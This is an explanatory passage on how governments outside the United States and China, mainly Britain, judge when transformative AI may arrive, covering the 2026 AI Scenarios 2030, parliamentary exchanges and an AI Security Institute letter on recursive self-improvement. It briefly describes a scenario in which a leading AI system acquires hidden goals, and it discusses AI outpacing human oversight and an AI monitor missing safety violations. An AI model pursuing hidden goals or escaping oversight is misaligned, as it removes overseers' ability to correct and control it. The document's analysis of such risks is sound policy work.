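# How governments outside the United States and China see the timeline to transformative AI

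## What counts as a government's view on AI timelines

An AI timeline is an expectation of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability, such as matching people at most mental work. Governments rely on timelines, openly or tacitly, whenever they decide how much to spend on testing AI systems, what schools should teach or how quickly to write new laws. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, but the effects will reach other countries too. The United Kingdom, the European Commission, the EU's member states and governments in Asia, the Gulf, Canada and Australia have therefore had to form expectations about when these capabilities will arrive. Their officials have voiced those expectations in speeches, scenario exercises and advisers' letters, though it is easy to read a prediction into a text that doesn't make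 one.

### What the date refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and the difference between "most" and "all" is large. The Government Office for Science advises British ministers on science. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines AGI in the glossary by performance across "most cognitive tasks", but also cites a stricter definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, under which the system can do any cognitive task that a person can.

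Superintelligence is a higher bar: AI that far exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field.

Transformative AI, by contrast, means AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, and added a definition that is easier to check. Under one of its criteria, AI would qualify if it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Karnofsky also allowed that a narrower system could transform the world, for example by speeding up science enough, even if it remained poor at much of what people do and so never counted as AGI.

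People use "transformative AI" much more loosely than Open Philanthropy defined it. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some writers use the term for change on the scale of electricity, while others imply that existing systems already qualify. A minister who calls AI a new industrial revolution may therefore not be making a specific prediction.

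Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, without human involvement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development. Systems that help with only parts of that work, such as writing code, don't meet it. The process matters for timelines because it could bring every later date forward, so a government that expected it in 2028 would need a special reason to expect AGI only in 2045.

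Forecasts of AI timelines depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap must come from the wording, since a machine able to do every task could presumably do every job. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and other forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates, so neither year is a good guide to current opinion. The gap still shows why it matters to check what each date refers to before comparing two governments' timelines.

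People who agree on which capability they are forecasting may also be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when such a system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may not hold. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on work until 2045 could both be right. A security agency has reason to care about the earlier date, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is on sale, while an education ministry can focus on the later one.

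The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the AGI threshold, because it lacks a precise definition and AI could have transformative effects well before anyone reaches it. That is sensible advice, but it makes an official timeline harder to identify.

### Forecasts, and statements that resemble them

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a date, ideally with a probability. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A reader can dispute the capability, the period or the probability. Officials are seldom so exact. The closest *AI Scenarios 2030* comes is to call it likely that systems approximating human-level performance will emerge in certain key domains "within the next few years". This is a vague forecast, because it does not name the domains and "the next few years" has no clear end.

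A scenario describes a possible future, not necessarily a likely one, so that officials can test policy against it. In one of the five scenarios in the same publication, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Estimating likelihood was outside the publication's scope, so it is a misreading to quote 2029 as the year in which Britain expects this to happen.

Planning assumptions are closer to forecasts. An institution that adopts one prepares for a future without asserting that it will come. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own use, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept only the three scenarios that include it. It explained that the question for the health system is how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. Read strictly, that reason is itself a small forecast, and it is often this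 hard to separate preparing for something from expecting it. A forecast, a scenario and a planning assumption can all appear in one publication, as they do here, so one has to classify sentences rather than whole documents.

Governments also state targets, meaning capabilities or results that they want by a certain date. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, aims to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. This diplomatic target gives some indication of how urgent Burnham thinks the matter is, but not of when any capability will arrive. Similarly, a government could want a home-built frontier model by 2030 without expecting to have one by then.

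A competitive deadline is a period within which a government says it must act or fall behind its rivals, such as the European Commission's window of 12 to 18 months. Officials could give the same deadline whether they expected AGI in three years or in thirty.

Finally, officials repeat other people's forecasts. In 2023 British civil servants asked experts when a first AGI might arrive. The answers, recorded in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The government adopted none of them, so neither 2025 nor 2070 is a British government estimate. Repetition is harder to spot when the speaker doesn't name a source. This is partly why it is hard to interpret the 2025 remark by Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, that AI would approach human reasoning the following year.

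### Who speaks for a state

A head of government comes closest to speaking for the whole government. On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of the House of Commons that questions the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said that the world could be approaching a moment when AI development involves little or no human input. Burnham gave no year or probability, so the statement is a warning rather than a forecast.

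A prime minister's prediction about AI does not legally bind the state. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted guiding principles on when a country's unilateral declaration creates an obligation. A declaration may do so if the state makes it publicly and shows "the will to be bound". Heads of government and foreign ministers can make such declarations by virtue of their office. A promise to submit AI systems to inspection might qualify, but a prediction that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 would not, because it commits the state to nothing. Predictions gain force domestically when a government writes them into a budget or a bill.

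Ministers also speak for the government, but less reliably. Under the British convention of collective responsibility, they are supposed to defend agreed positions in public. Enforcement depends on how serious the breach is and how strong the prime minister is, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. As foreign secretary between 2016 and 2018, Boris Johnson set out positions in articles and interviews that were not government policy, and the prime minister, Theresa May, decided not to discipline him. So a date for AGI that a minister mentions in an interview may be only a personal opinion, unless colleagues repeat it or policy follows from it. Germany's constitution lets each minister run a department independently within the chancellor's guidelines, so a minister there may well be giving the department's view and not the cabinet's.

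A chief scientist can back a paper that is not government policy. Angela McLean, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, signed the foreword to *AI Scenarios 2030*, and staff from 13 departments and agencies took part in the workshops behind it. McLean wants the whole government to use the scenarios as a shared baseline, yet the publication opens with "This is not a statement of policy." The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attached a similar disclaimer to *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Given these disclaimers, such papers are good evidence of what officials think plausible enough to prepare for, but the government as a whole has not endorsed the dates in them.

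The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models and researches their risks. It sits inside the same department, so its staff are part of the government, but their findings are expert advice. Its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the day before the committee hearing. Burnham asked for the letter to be made public, and the government's website lists it as correspondence, a category separate from policy papers. The letter carries the institute's authority, except for the points that Burnham then repeated to the committee, which carry a prime minister's authority.

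Parliamentary committees belong to the legislature. They can question ministers and press them to act, but the government may reject their recommendations. An opposition member speaks at most for a party, even if that member is senior and likely to hold office later. Outside advisers have even less claim to speak for a government. The Government Office for Science took advice from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Mike Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, among others, and cautioned that its text does not necessarily reflect their views. Similarly, a government that asks for an adviser's timeline does not thereby adopt it.

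### Governments without a frontier developer at home

Unlike the United States and China, most countries have no leading AI company within their borders. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its owner is American.

These governments therefore learn about progress second-hand. The 2023 UK government annex observed that people inside the companies may know more about the timing and abilities of the next generation of models, while those without access to models in development will struggle to keep track. But many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, the annex noted, and a company that seems close to a breakthrough finds it easier to attract investment. It is also difficult to track progress without relying on the companies. Sarma and colleagues regard the share of AI research done by AI as the most relevant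 early sign of a sudden jump in capability, and they think outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signals will do far worse than the laboratories that can measure it.

To prepare for the committee hearing, for example, Prime Minister Burnham heard from AISI and spoke to Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, pressing both on what they were seeing in their own research. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) describes AISI as the body that keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as those countries develop more powerful systems.

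These governments also have less influence over when transformative AI arrives. An American or Chinese official who names a year for AGI may partly be announcing a national plan, while a Canadian official is estimating what foreign companies will achieve. Countries outside the frontier also have to consider when their own agencies and firms will be allowed to use such a system, which could be well after it exists. The Government Office for Science expects the fortunes of these countries to depend on access to the technology and on partnerships.

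The European Commission is unusual in this group because it is the executive body of the European Union rather than a national government. The EU's 27 member states have their own governments, which don't have to share the Commission president's expectations about AI. But the Commission proposes the EU's laws and long-term budget, and it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If it misjudges when powerful AI will arrive, this will affect companies and taxpayers in all 27 countries.

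## The British government's five scenarios for AI in 2030

Among governments outside the United States and China, Britain's has published the most detailed account of how it thinks about when transformative AI might arrive. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, describes five versions of the year 2030. The Government Office for Science developed them with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The scenarios differ in how capable AI has become, who controls it and how it has affected jobs. In three of them, AI matches or surpasses people at most mental work by 2030. The office doesn't say how likely any of the five is.

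### From 32 possible futures to five

The method dates from 2023, when Britain was about to host the AI Safety Summit and the Government Office for Science needed a first set of scenarios quickly. That set, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, is dated January 2024, but the public did not see it until April 2025. Each scenario listed turning points in 2025, and almost a third of that year had passed by the time readers saw them.

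More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the scenarios. The team began with 27 important but highly uncertain factors in the future of AI, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

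The office drew an axis for each of these, with a plausible extreme at either end. The capability axis ran from generative AI that improved gradually under human oversight to an "initial AGI" that could set its own goals and improve itself. The office admitted that two-ended axes were unrealistically simple, but they limited the possible futures to the 32 combinations of the five axes' extremes.

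The team then compared every pair of outcomes to find those that could hardly occur together. The experts thought, for instance, that very capable AI would fit best with tight control by large companies, which have the money and computing power to build it. Removing the least coherent combinations left 13, and the experts voted to help choose a final five. They were choosing for variety rather than likelihood, so in one of the five scenarios, the most capable AI is open to everyone, the reverse of what they had thought most natural.

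For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote the evidence and all the narratives but kept the uncertainties broadly the same. After comments from peer reviewers, it made job losses a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from how AI affects employment. It also moved constraints, such as shortages of data or computing power, under capability, because they affect it directly. The six uncertainties allow 64 combinations of extremes, but four of the five scenarios are reworked from the earlier set and only one, Augmented Growth, is new.

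The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis. Scores of 1 and 5 mark the plausible limits for 2030, so even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
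| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### What AI can do in each scenario

The five scenarios rest on three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

In the scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. It still beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering. It writes nearly all code and completes tasks in these fields that would take an experienced person days. On other well-defined tasks, it is about as good as a competent human assistant. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. AI speeds up AI research but doesn't fully automate it.

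This technology appears in both the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short and current designs reach their limits. Organisations give AI little autonomy, and job losses are mostly confined to junior roles. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones. This helps small companies, but it also lets criminals automate cyberattacks that last weeks.

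If progress continues at its recent pace, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, and needs people mainly for high-level direction. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so unemployment stays stable while the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, which reaches this level in 2029, companies replace staff instead. Unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes to two American companies. The two scenarios have the same capability score but nearly opposite labour markets, so a government could not predict the effects of such AI just from knowing when it would arrive.

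Take-Off is the only scenario on the fastest trajectory. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years. Recursive self-improvement causes this, along with continued gains from larger models and better algorithms. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, and its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race. The American government gets the best systems first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which include Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that.

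AGI, as the office's glossary defines it, exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. The office chose the scenarios for contrast, so this does not mean it puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%. In the Take-Off scenario, AI also comes close to superintelligence, but it has a significant advantage over experts only in certain domains.

The slower scenarios don't rule out transformative AI either. Each scenario has a short outlook to 2040. For Slow Burn, the office warns that a sudden breakthrough in AI design could catch institutions off guard. For Open Frontier, it writes that transformative AI may arrive "within the decade", apparently meaning the 2030s. Even in its most cautious scenario, the office treats a delay of perhaps ten years as more plausible than a permanent halt.

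### The evidence on capability

The range is wide because the evidence the Government Office for Science collected supports both early and late dates. The computing power that companies use to train AI models has grown by more than 400% a year since 2010, and the largest clusters of AI chips could be up to 20 times as powerful in 2028 as in 2026. Models also improve when developers let them compute for longer before answering. The office cites measurements by the research group METR showing rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but cautions that its own faster scenarios don't simply extend that trend.

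On the other hand, much of the recent progress may have come from growth in computing power, in which case progress would slow if that growth did. Before 2030, developers could also run out of public text written by people, although synthetic data may make up for it. Models also have no natural way to keep learning from experience once they are in use. Developers can retrain them periodically, but this sometimes makes them forget things they had learned.

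The timing of AGI depends mostly on the difference between work that a computer can check and work that it can't. Software can test whether a program runs, so developers can automatically give a model feedback on its attempts at scale. A scientific hypothesis or a business strategy is much harder to check. The office lists three developments that could each help bring AGI before 2030: continued gains from longer computation, a way to reward models for work that is hard to check, or evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. AGI could come much later than 2030 if the transformer, the design behind current systems, has fundamental limits.

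The same difference affects recursive self-improvement. Fully automating AI research probably requires original ideas and good judgement about which experiments to run. Without these, decisions would become the bottleneck in an otherwise automated laboratory. In June 2026 the office thought general-purpose systems still struggled to produce original insights, though it saw signs of progress. These conditions are arguably more useful to a department than a date, because officials can check whether they have been met.

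The scenarios with more adoption and more job losses also require the world's stock of AI chips to keep growing exponentially, AI to become much cheaper than an employee, and Britain to keep its access to the models.

### How the range moved after 2023

The office changed its capability scale between the 2023 and 2026 scenarios, so the lower scores in 2026 do not necessarily mean that it became more sceptical about AI. The 2023 scenarios scored 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the 2026 scenarios score 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1.

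The Government Office for Science raised the low end of its AI scenarios considerably in three years. In AI Disappoints, the slowest scenario in its first set, systems in 2030 struggle with tasks that have several steps and usually need close human oversight. In Slow Burn, the slowest scenario in the later set, AI writes nearly all code and does days' worth of an expert's work in fields where the results can be checked. In the first set, the office treated a similar ability as extraordinary. It appears there only in the fastest scenario, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, where a company claims to have built AGI shortly before 2030 and its system can work on one task for several days or weeks. That duration is the machine's working time, while the one in Slow Burn is a person's, but expectations have clearly risen.

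The most extreme scenario also goes further than it did in 2023. That year the office left superintelligence out of the scenarios and listed it as a "wildcard", a radical outcome that was "possible, but not likely" by 2030, in which AI improves itself until it surpasses all people at all tasks. The 2023 scenario On a Knife Edge included only evidence that a system might be capable of rapid self-improvement, which existing safety mechanisms had so far contained. In Take-Off the self-improvement has happened, though with a less extreme result than in the wildcard. The office has moved the idea from a list of shocks to the set of futures against which every department should test its plans. This suggests that officials take it more seriously than they did, though the office doesn't say that it now considers it likely.

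The Government Office for Science says it changed the scenarios because AI systems had turned from chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks, investment had soared, and China had become a stronger competitor. It dropped the name AI Disappoints because it now thought AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", since companies would find new uses for the models even if they stopped improving. It merged the two scenarios that had scored 5 on capability because they overlapped. This made room for Augmented Growth, which it added to balance risks with opportunities. The number of top scores fell from two to one because of this merger, so the fall tells us little about expectations. The office doesn't explain why the scenario about job losses fell from 4 to 3 on capability, though the new scale may account for it.

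### Testing a policy against two scenarios

The Government Office for Science mainly recommends using the scenarios to stress-test policies. Officials imagine the same policy in each future and look for the points where it fails. The office's first set of scenarios included a grid for this. For each scenario, officials ask what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what the department should change now.

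Suppose that in 2027 a British government offers 100,000 office workers a year-long course in supervising AI agents. This policy is invented, but the conditions come from the 2026 scenarios. In the Slow Burn scenario, the course does reasonably well because many office workers manage several agents and check on them periodically, and employers pay more for judgement and oversight. The main problem is the size of the course, since AI creates only a limited number of new jobs and some graduates may not find one.

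The same course fails in the Transformation Economy scenario. From 2029, agents carry out entire projects, people overrule them less and less, and large companies operate with very few staff. The graduates have trained for jobs that disappear soon after they qualify. New jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. The government is also less able to correct its mistake, because income tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises.

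The department could use the comparison to improve the policy. It could shorten the course, so that people lose less if it becomes useless, and prepare a second one for work in care or construction. It could also monitor entry-level hiring, which collapses in the Transformation Economy scenario, and switch people to the second course if hiring falls sharply. But the department can't use the exercise to decide how many of the 100,000 places to put in each course at the start, because that depends on which future is more likely.

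### The case for and against leaving out probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not say how likely each scenario is, and it justifies this by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. An insurer faces risk, because past accidents show roughly how often future ones will happen. The office argues that with AI even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that such uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Planners who are told which future is most likely may also stop thinking about the others.

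*Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), an earlier paper from the Government Office for Science, called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. Such forecasts can rely on a narrow group of experts and may leave out regulation, public acceptance or the effects of combining several AI systems. Surveys about AI can also have small or unrepresentative samples. These are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but the office added that forecasts are stronger when combined with qualitative insight.

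The scenarios also overlap, and the real future could contain parts of several or move from one to another, so five probabilities that add up to 100% would make little sense. This problem is much smaller for the three capability trajectories, because progress will slow, continue or take off. The boundaries are vague, but an expert could give rough odds for each.

A department doesn't need precise odds either. Suppose that preparing the second course costs £10 million and would save £100 million if Transformation Economy came about. The preparation is worth the money if the chance of that scenario is above 10%. The department doesn't need to know whether the chance is 15% or 40%, but it needs some reason to believe that it isn't 2%. Some measures, such as teaching people to use AI safely, avoid the problem because they help in every scenario. Measures that help in only one scenario have to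 compete for money, and it is hard to rank them without a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

The decision to leave out British government action is easier to defend, because officials can't test a new law against a scenario that already includes it. But every scenario then assumes that the government will do nothing before 2030, which the Government Office for Science itself called "implausible". The decision also makes the scenarios gloomier. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought that a good outcome would require government action, so the first set had no largely favourable scenario. Augmented Growth fills that gap, but it doesn't fully leave out British action, since its safety depends partly on standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes nations, which include Britain. Officials who tested a proposal for such standards against this scenario would find much of the proposal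 already in place.

The fact that the scenarios leave out British policy is also a poor reason to omit probabilities for how capable AI will be by 2030. British ministers have little influence over how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models, so those probabilities would be similar whatever the government did.

Officials can probably write more freely because the scenarios are not government policy. Ministers would find it awkward to endorse a text in which the United States withholds its best AI from allies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a similar distance from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same period and carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Readers sometimes overlook this distinction. A trade press article, the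 Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), presented one of the British findings, that a few companies will go on dominating frontier AI, as something that "the government expects".

The scenarios don't come with probabilities, so people who use them tend to supply their own. In 2023 researchers showed the first set to 32 members of the public, who saw widespread job disruption as inevitable but disagreed about whether AI Disappoints was realistic. The health department made a similar judgement when it set aside Slow Burn and Open Frontier. That may well be the right choice, but the Government Office for Science had far more evidence about the pace of AI than the department and was better placed to say how safe it is to ignore a slowdown.

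## British warnings about AI that improves itself

In June 2026, one of five British scenarios included recursive self-improvement. By the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was telling Parliament that it had come much closer. The tone changed quickly, but British governments had been writing about the dangers of human-level AI for five years. Like the earliest of those warnings, Burnham's gave no date.

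### From a long-term risk to a summit

The National AI Strategy, which Boris Johnson's government presented to Parliament in September 2021, was mostly a ten-year plan for investment, skills and regulation. In one passage, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, which would pursue goals its makers did not intend. It gave no indication of timing beyond "long term". The passage has more formal authority than the discussion papers that followed because the strategy was official policy. But it commits the government to very little, since a government can take a risk seriously and still think it is decades away.

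Two years later, civil servants collected dates from their own experts. The UK government's 2023 annex on future risks also cites surveys from 2011 to 2022, in which the date for even odds of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible sooner, within five to ten years (2028 to 2033). Much of the disagreement was about whether existing designs would keep gaining new abilities if companies added enough computing power and data. Some experts believed they would. Others expected this approach to reach its limits, and thought that progress at the same pace would need further breakthroughs in design.

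The annex covered self-improvement only briefly. Officials noted that companies might take a first step towards it by using AI to produce training data or to give feedback to another model during training. They also warned that if risky capabilities developed quickly or unexpectedly, "mitigations could be outpaced". In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) made nearly the same point, but about the course AI development was already on.

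The annex was background reading for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a speech the week before, the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called losing control of AI altogether an extreme and very unlikely case, and said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. At the summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a joint declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. They did not say when such models would exist, which probably made it easier for governments with very different timelines to sign.

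### Two dates in the House of Lords

On 3 February 2026 the Labour peer Luciana Berger asked the government when it thought superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, gave no official estimate. According to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, he said that there was considerable debate and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years". Leong had not said this, but he did not correct her, so the exchange could be read as a government forecast of superintelligence by about 2028.

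Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, gave a much later date, saying that most experts predict AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He named no source, but the range resembles the early end of the surveys that officials had summarised in 2023. It was a reasonable account of earlier expert opinion but was out of date by 2026, when many forecasters had moved to earlier dates. The difference in terms does not explain the gap between his date and Berger's, because AGI is a lower bar than the superintelligence Berger had asked about and should arrive earlier.

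Ranger used the late date to argue for a different priority. Ranger said the UK was already in "a global battle" and small British AI companies were complaining that they couldn't win government contracts. Ranger declared an interest as co-founder of a business group with more than 200 such companies as members. Leong agreed that the issue deserved attention and listed the help available to small firms, but did not address the date.

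Two other peers wanted the government to study the question properly. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, cited the second International AI Safety Report, published that day, which found that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated. He proposed that AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, convene an expert group on progress towards superintelligence. Lord Markham, a Conservative, had been struck by Elon Musk's prediction that robots will outnumber people, and asked whether Britain's best minds were working on their own forecast.

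Leong answered Tarassenko by citing more than 30 tests that AISI had run in the previous couple of months, and answered Markham with figures for spending on AI. Tests of existing models are useful, but a minister can't use them to work out when a much more capable one will exist. Four months later the Government Office for Science published its five scenarios, which are closer to what Markham wanted but aren't forecasts because they don't include probabilities.

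### The AI Security Institute's letter

During the autumn, the AI Security Institute (AISI) turned its attention to what happens inside AI companies before they release a model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, its staff wrote that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and that risks were emerging earlier, "during AI development itself".

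On 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI that improves itself. They began by saying that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the next day, describes how AI agents write and run code, repair the software that researchers depend on and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so this is not yet recursive self-improvement.

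Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that De Zoete and Burnikell supported the claim with figures from two companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

The rise at Anthropic is remarkable for six months, but it leaves the company far short of the RAND review's threshold for recursive self-improvement, which is the automation of all or nearly all research. The remaining three quarters may also be harder to automate, since they probably include many of the decisions about what to investigate. OpenAI's figure shows how heavily the company uses its agents, but not how much they contribute to its progress. The figures are therefore strong evidence that companies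 are automating research quickly, but weaker evidence that they will be able to automate nearly all of it.

The claim that development has sped up has some independent support. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agrees with this estimate.

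AISI's directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the automation would go and whether it would end in recursive self-improvement. They repeated the phrase in their conclusion, where they said they believed that, if nothing changes, AI could improve faster than people's ability to keep it under control. They could believe this and still think it less likely than not. Their colleagues added in the primer that progress might slow down as well as speed up.

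They were more definite about the state of AI safety. *Burnham* (Self, 2026), a news report on the hearing, quotes them as seeing "no reliable evidence" that today's methods of making AI safe will still work on much more powerful models. They also told Burnham that no one knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They feared that as companies hand more of the research to AI, development would speed up and people would become less able to monitor it. AI is not yet a dependable monitor. Faisal reports that in AISI's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed.

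This argument compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of work to keep AI under control, so it does not depend on when AGI arrives. People could lose control of a system that falls short of AGI if safety research lagged far enough behind, and AGI could come early without disaster if the research kept up. That may be why de Zoete and Burnikell could write an urgent letter without settling on a timeline.

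They wrote that progress "could now move extremely quickly", and that governments might get clear proof of a sudden speed-up, or of a company nearing recursive self-improvement, only when it was "already under way". If they are right, ministers who wait for proof before acting will be too late to do much.

The same point makes the warning hard to test. If clear evidence arrives only at the last moment, its absence in 2027 or 2028 will hardly count against the warning from AISI's directors, and a sceptic could fairly ask what evidence would. AISI could help by saying in advance which observations would reassure it. These might include a year in which the share of research led by AI stopped rising, or one in which that share rose but the models improved no faster than before.

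### What Burnham told the Liaison Committee

The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, spoke of companies beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". This goes beyond what AISI had described, since people still direct the research. Burnham replied by reading out two passages from the letter, and between them said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

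The official transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that the remark was Burnham's own. Reuters attributed it to the letter, in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The error matters because the remark comes closer to a timeline than any other statement in the episode. In the passage Burnham had just read out, AISI's directors called the same prospect highly uncertain, and the prime minister himself concluded that it was much nearer.

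The two statements are compatible, since an event can become much more likely to happen soon and still be doubtful. But "a lot closer" does not specify a date. It would be true if Burnham had moved from expecting self-improvement in 2045 to expecting it in 2035, or from 2030 to 2027.

Burnham's talk of a tipping point is no more precise. The Prime Minister's Office said in a statement that afternoon that the world is "approaching" one, but ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham told the committee, "We're at the tipping point". The office also exaggerated when it described AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", since at least one of the experts whom civil servants consulted in 2023 had thought a first AGI might arrive in 2025.

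Some of the evidence Burnham gave MPs concerned AI-assisted cyberattacks, a different danger from self-improvement. Days earlier a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These facts show that AI is already useful to attackers, but they show little about whether it can design its own successor. According to The Straits Times, the agency wants Britain to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. A hospital or a power company can plan around that timeframe, but Burnham gave no comparable one for self-improvement.

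Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript of the exchange, including the four principles on which Burnham wants countries to agree:

- People should have control at every level, which means that AI does what they want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
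- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
- AI should be a force for good, with the most capable models in the hands of good actors and out of reach of bad ones.

These would form the basis of the Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign at their summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's Miami summit in mid-December 2026. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget set aside another £500 million to test frontier models, fund cyber defences and protect schools, hospitals and councils. This spending shows that ministers take the risks seriously, but most of it would be worthwhile even if AI never learned to improve itself.

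Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit to act, and told MPs that, on all the advice received, "the decisive decisions" would have to be taken during Britain's time in the G20 chair. This may mean Burnham thinks companies could build AI that improves itself by the end of 2027. It may also mean only that rules agreed early will be hard to change later, which would be true even if the technology were ten years away. Any leader about to chair the G20 also has a reason to call the coming year decisive.

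Burnham took care not to sound alarmist, telling MPs that AI would bring huge gains to society "in the next decade", for instance in health research. This was the only forecast in the exchange with a timeframe.

### Guardrails, a power to stop or a ban

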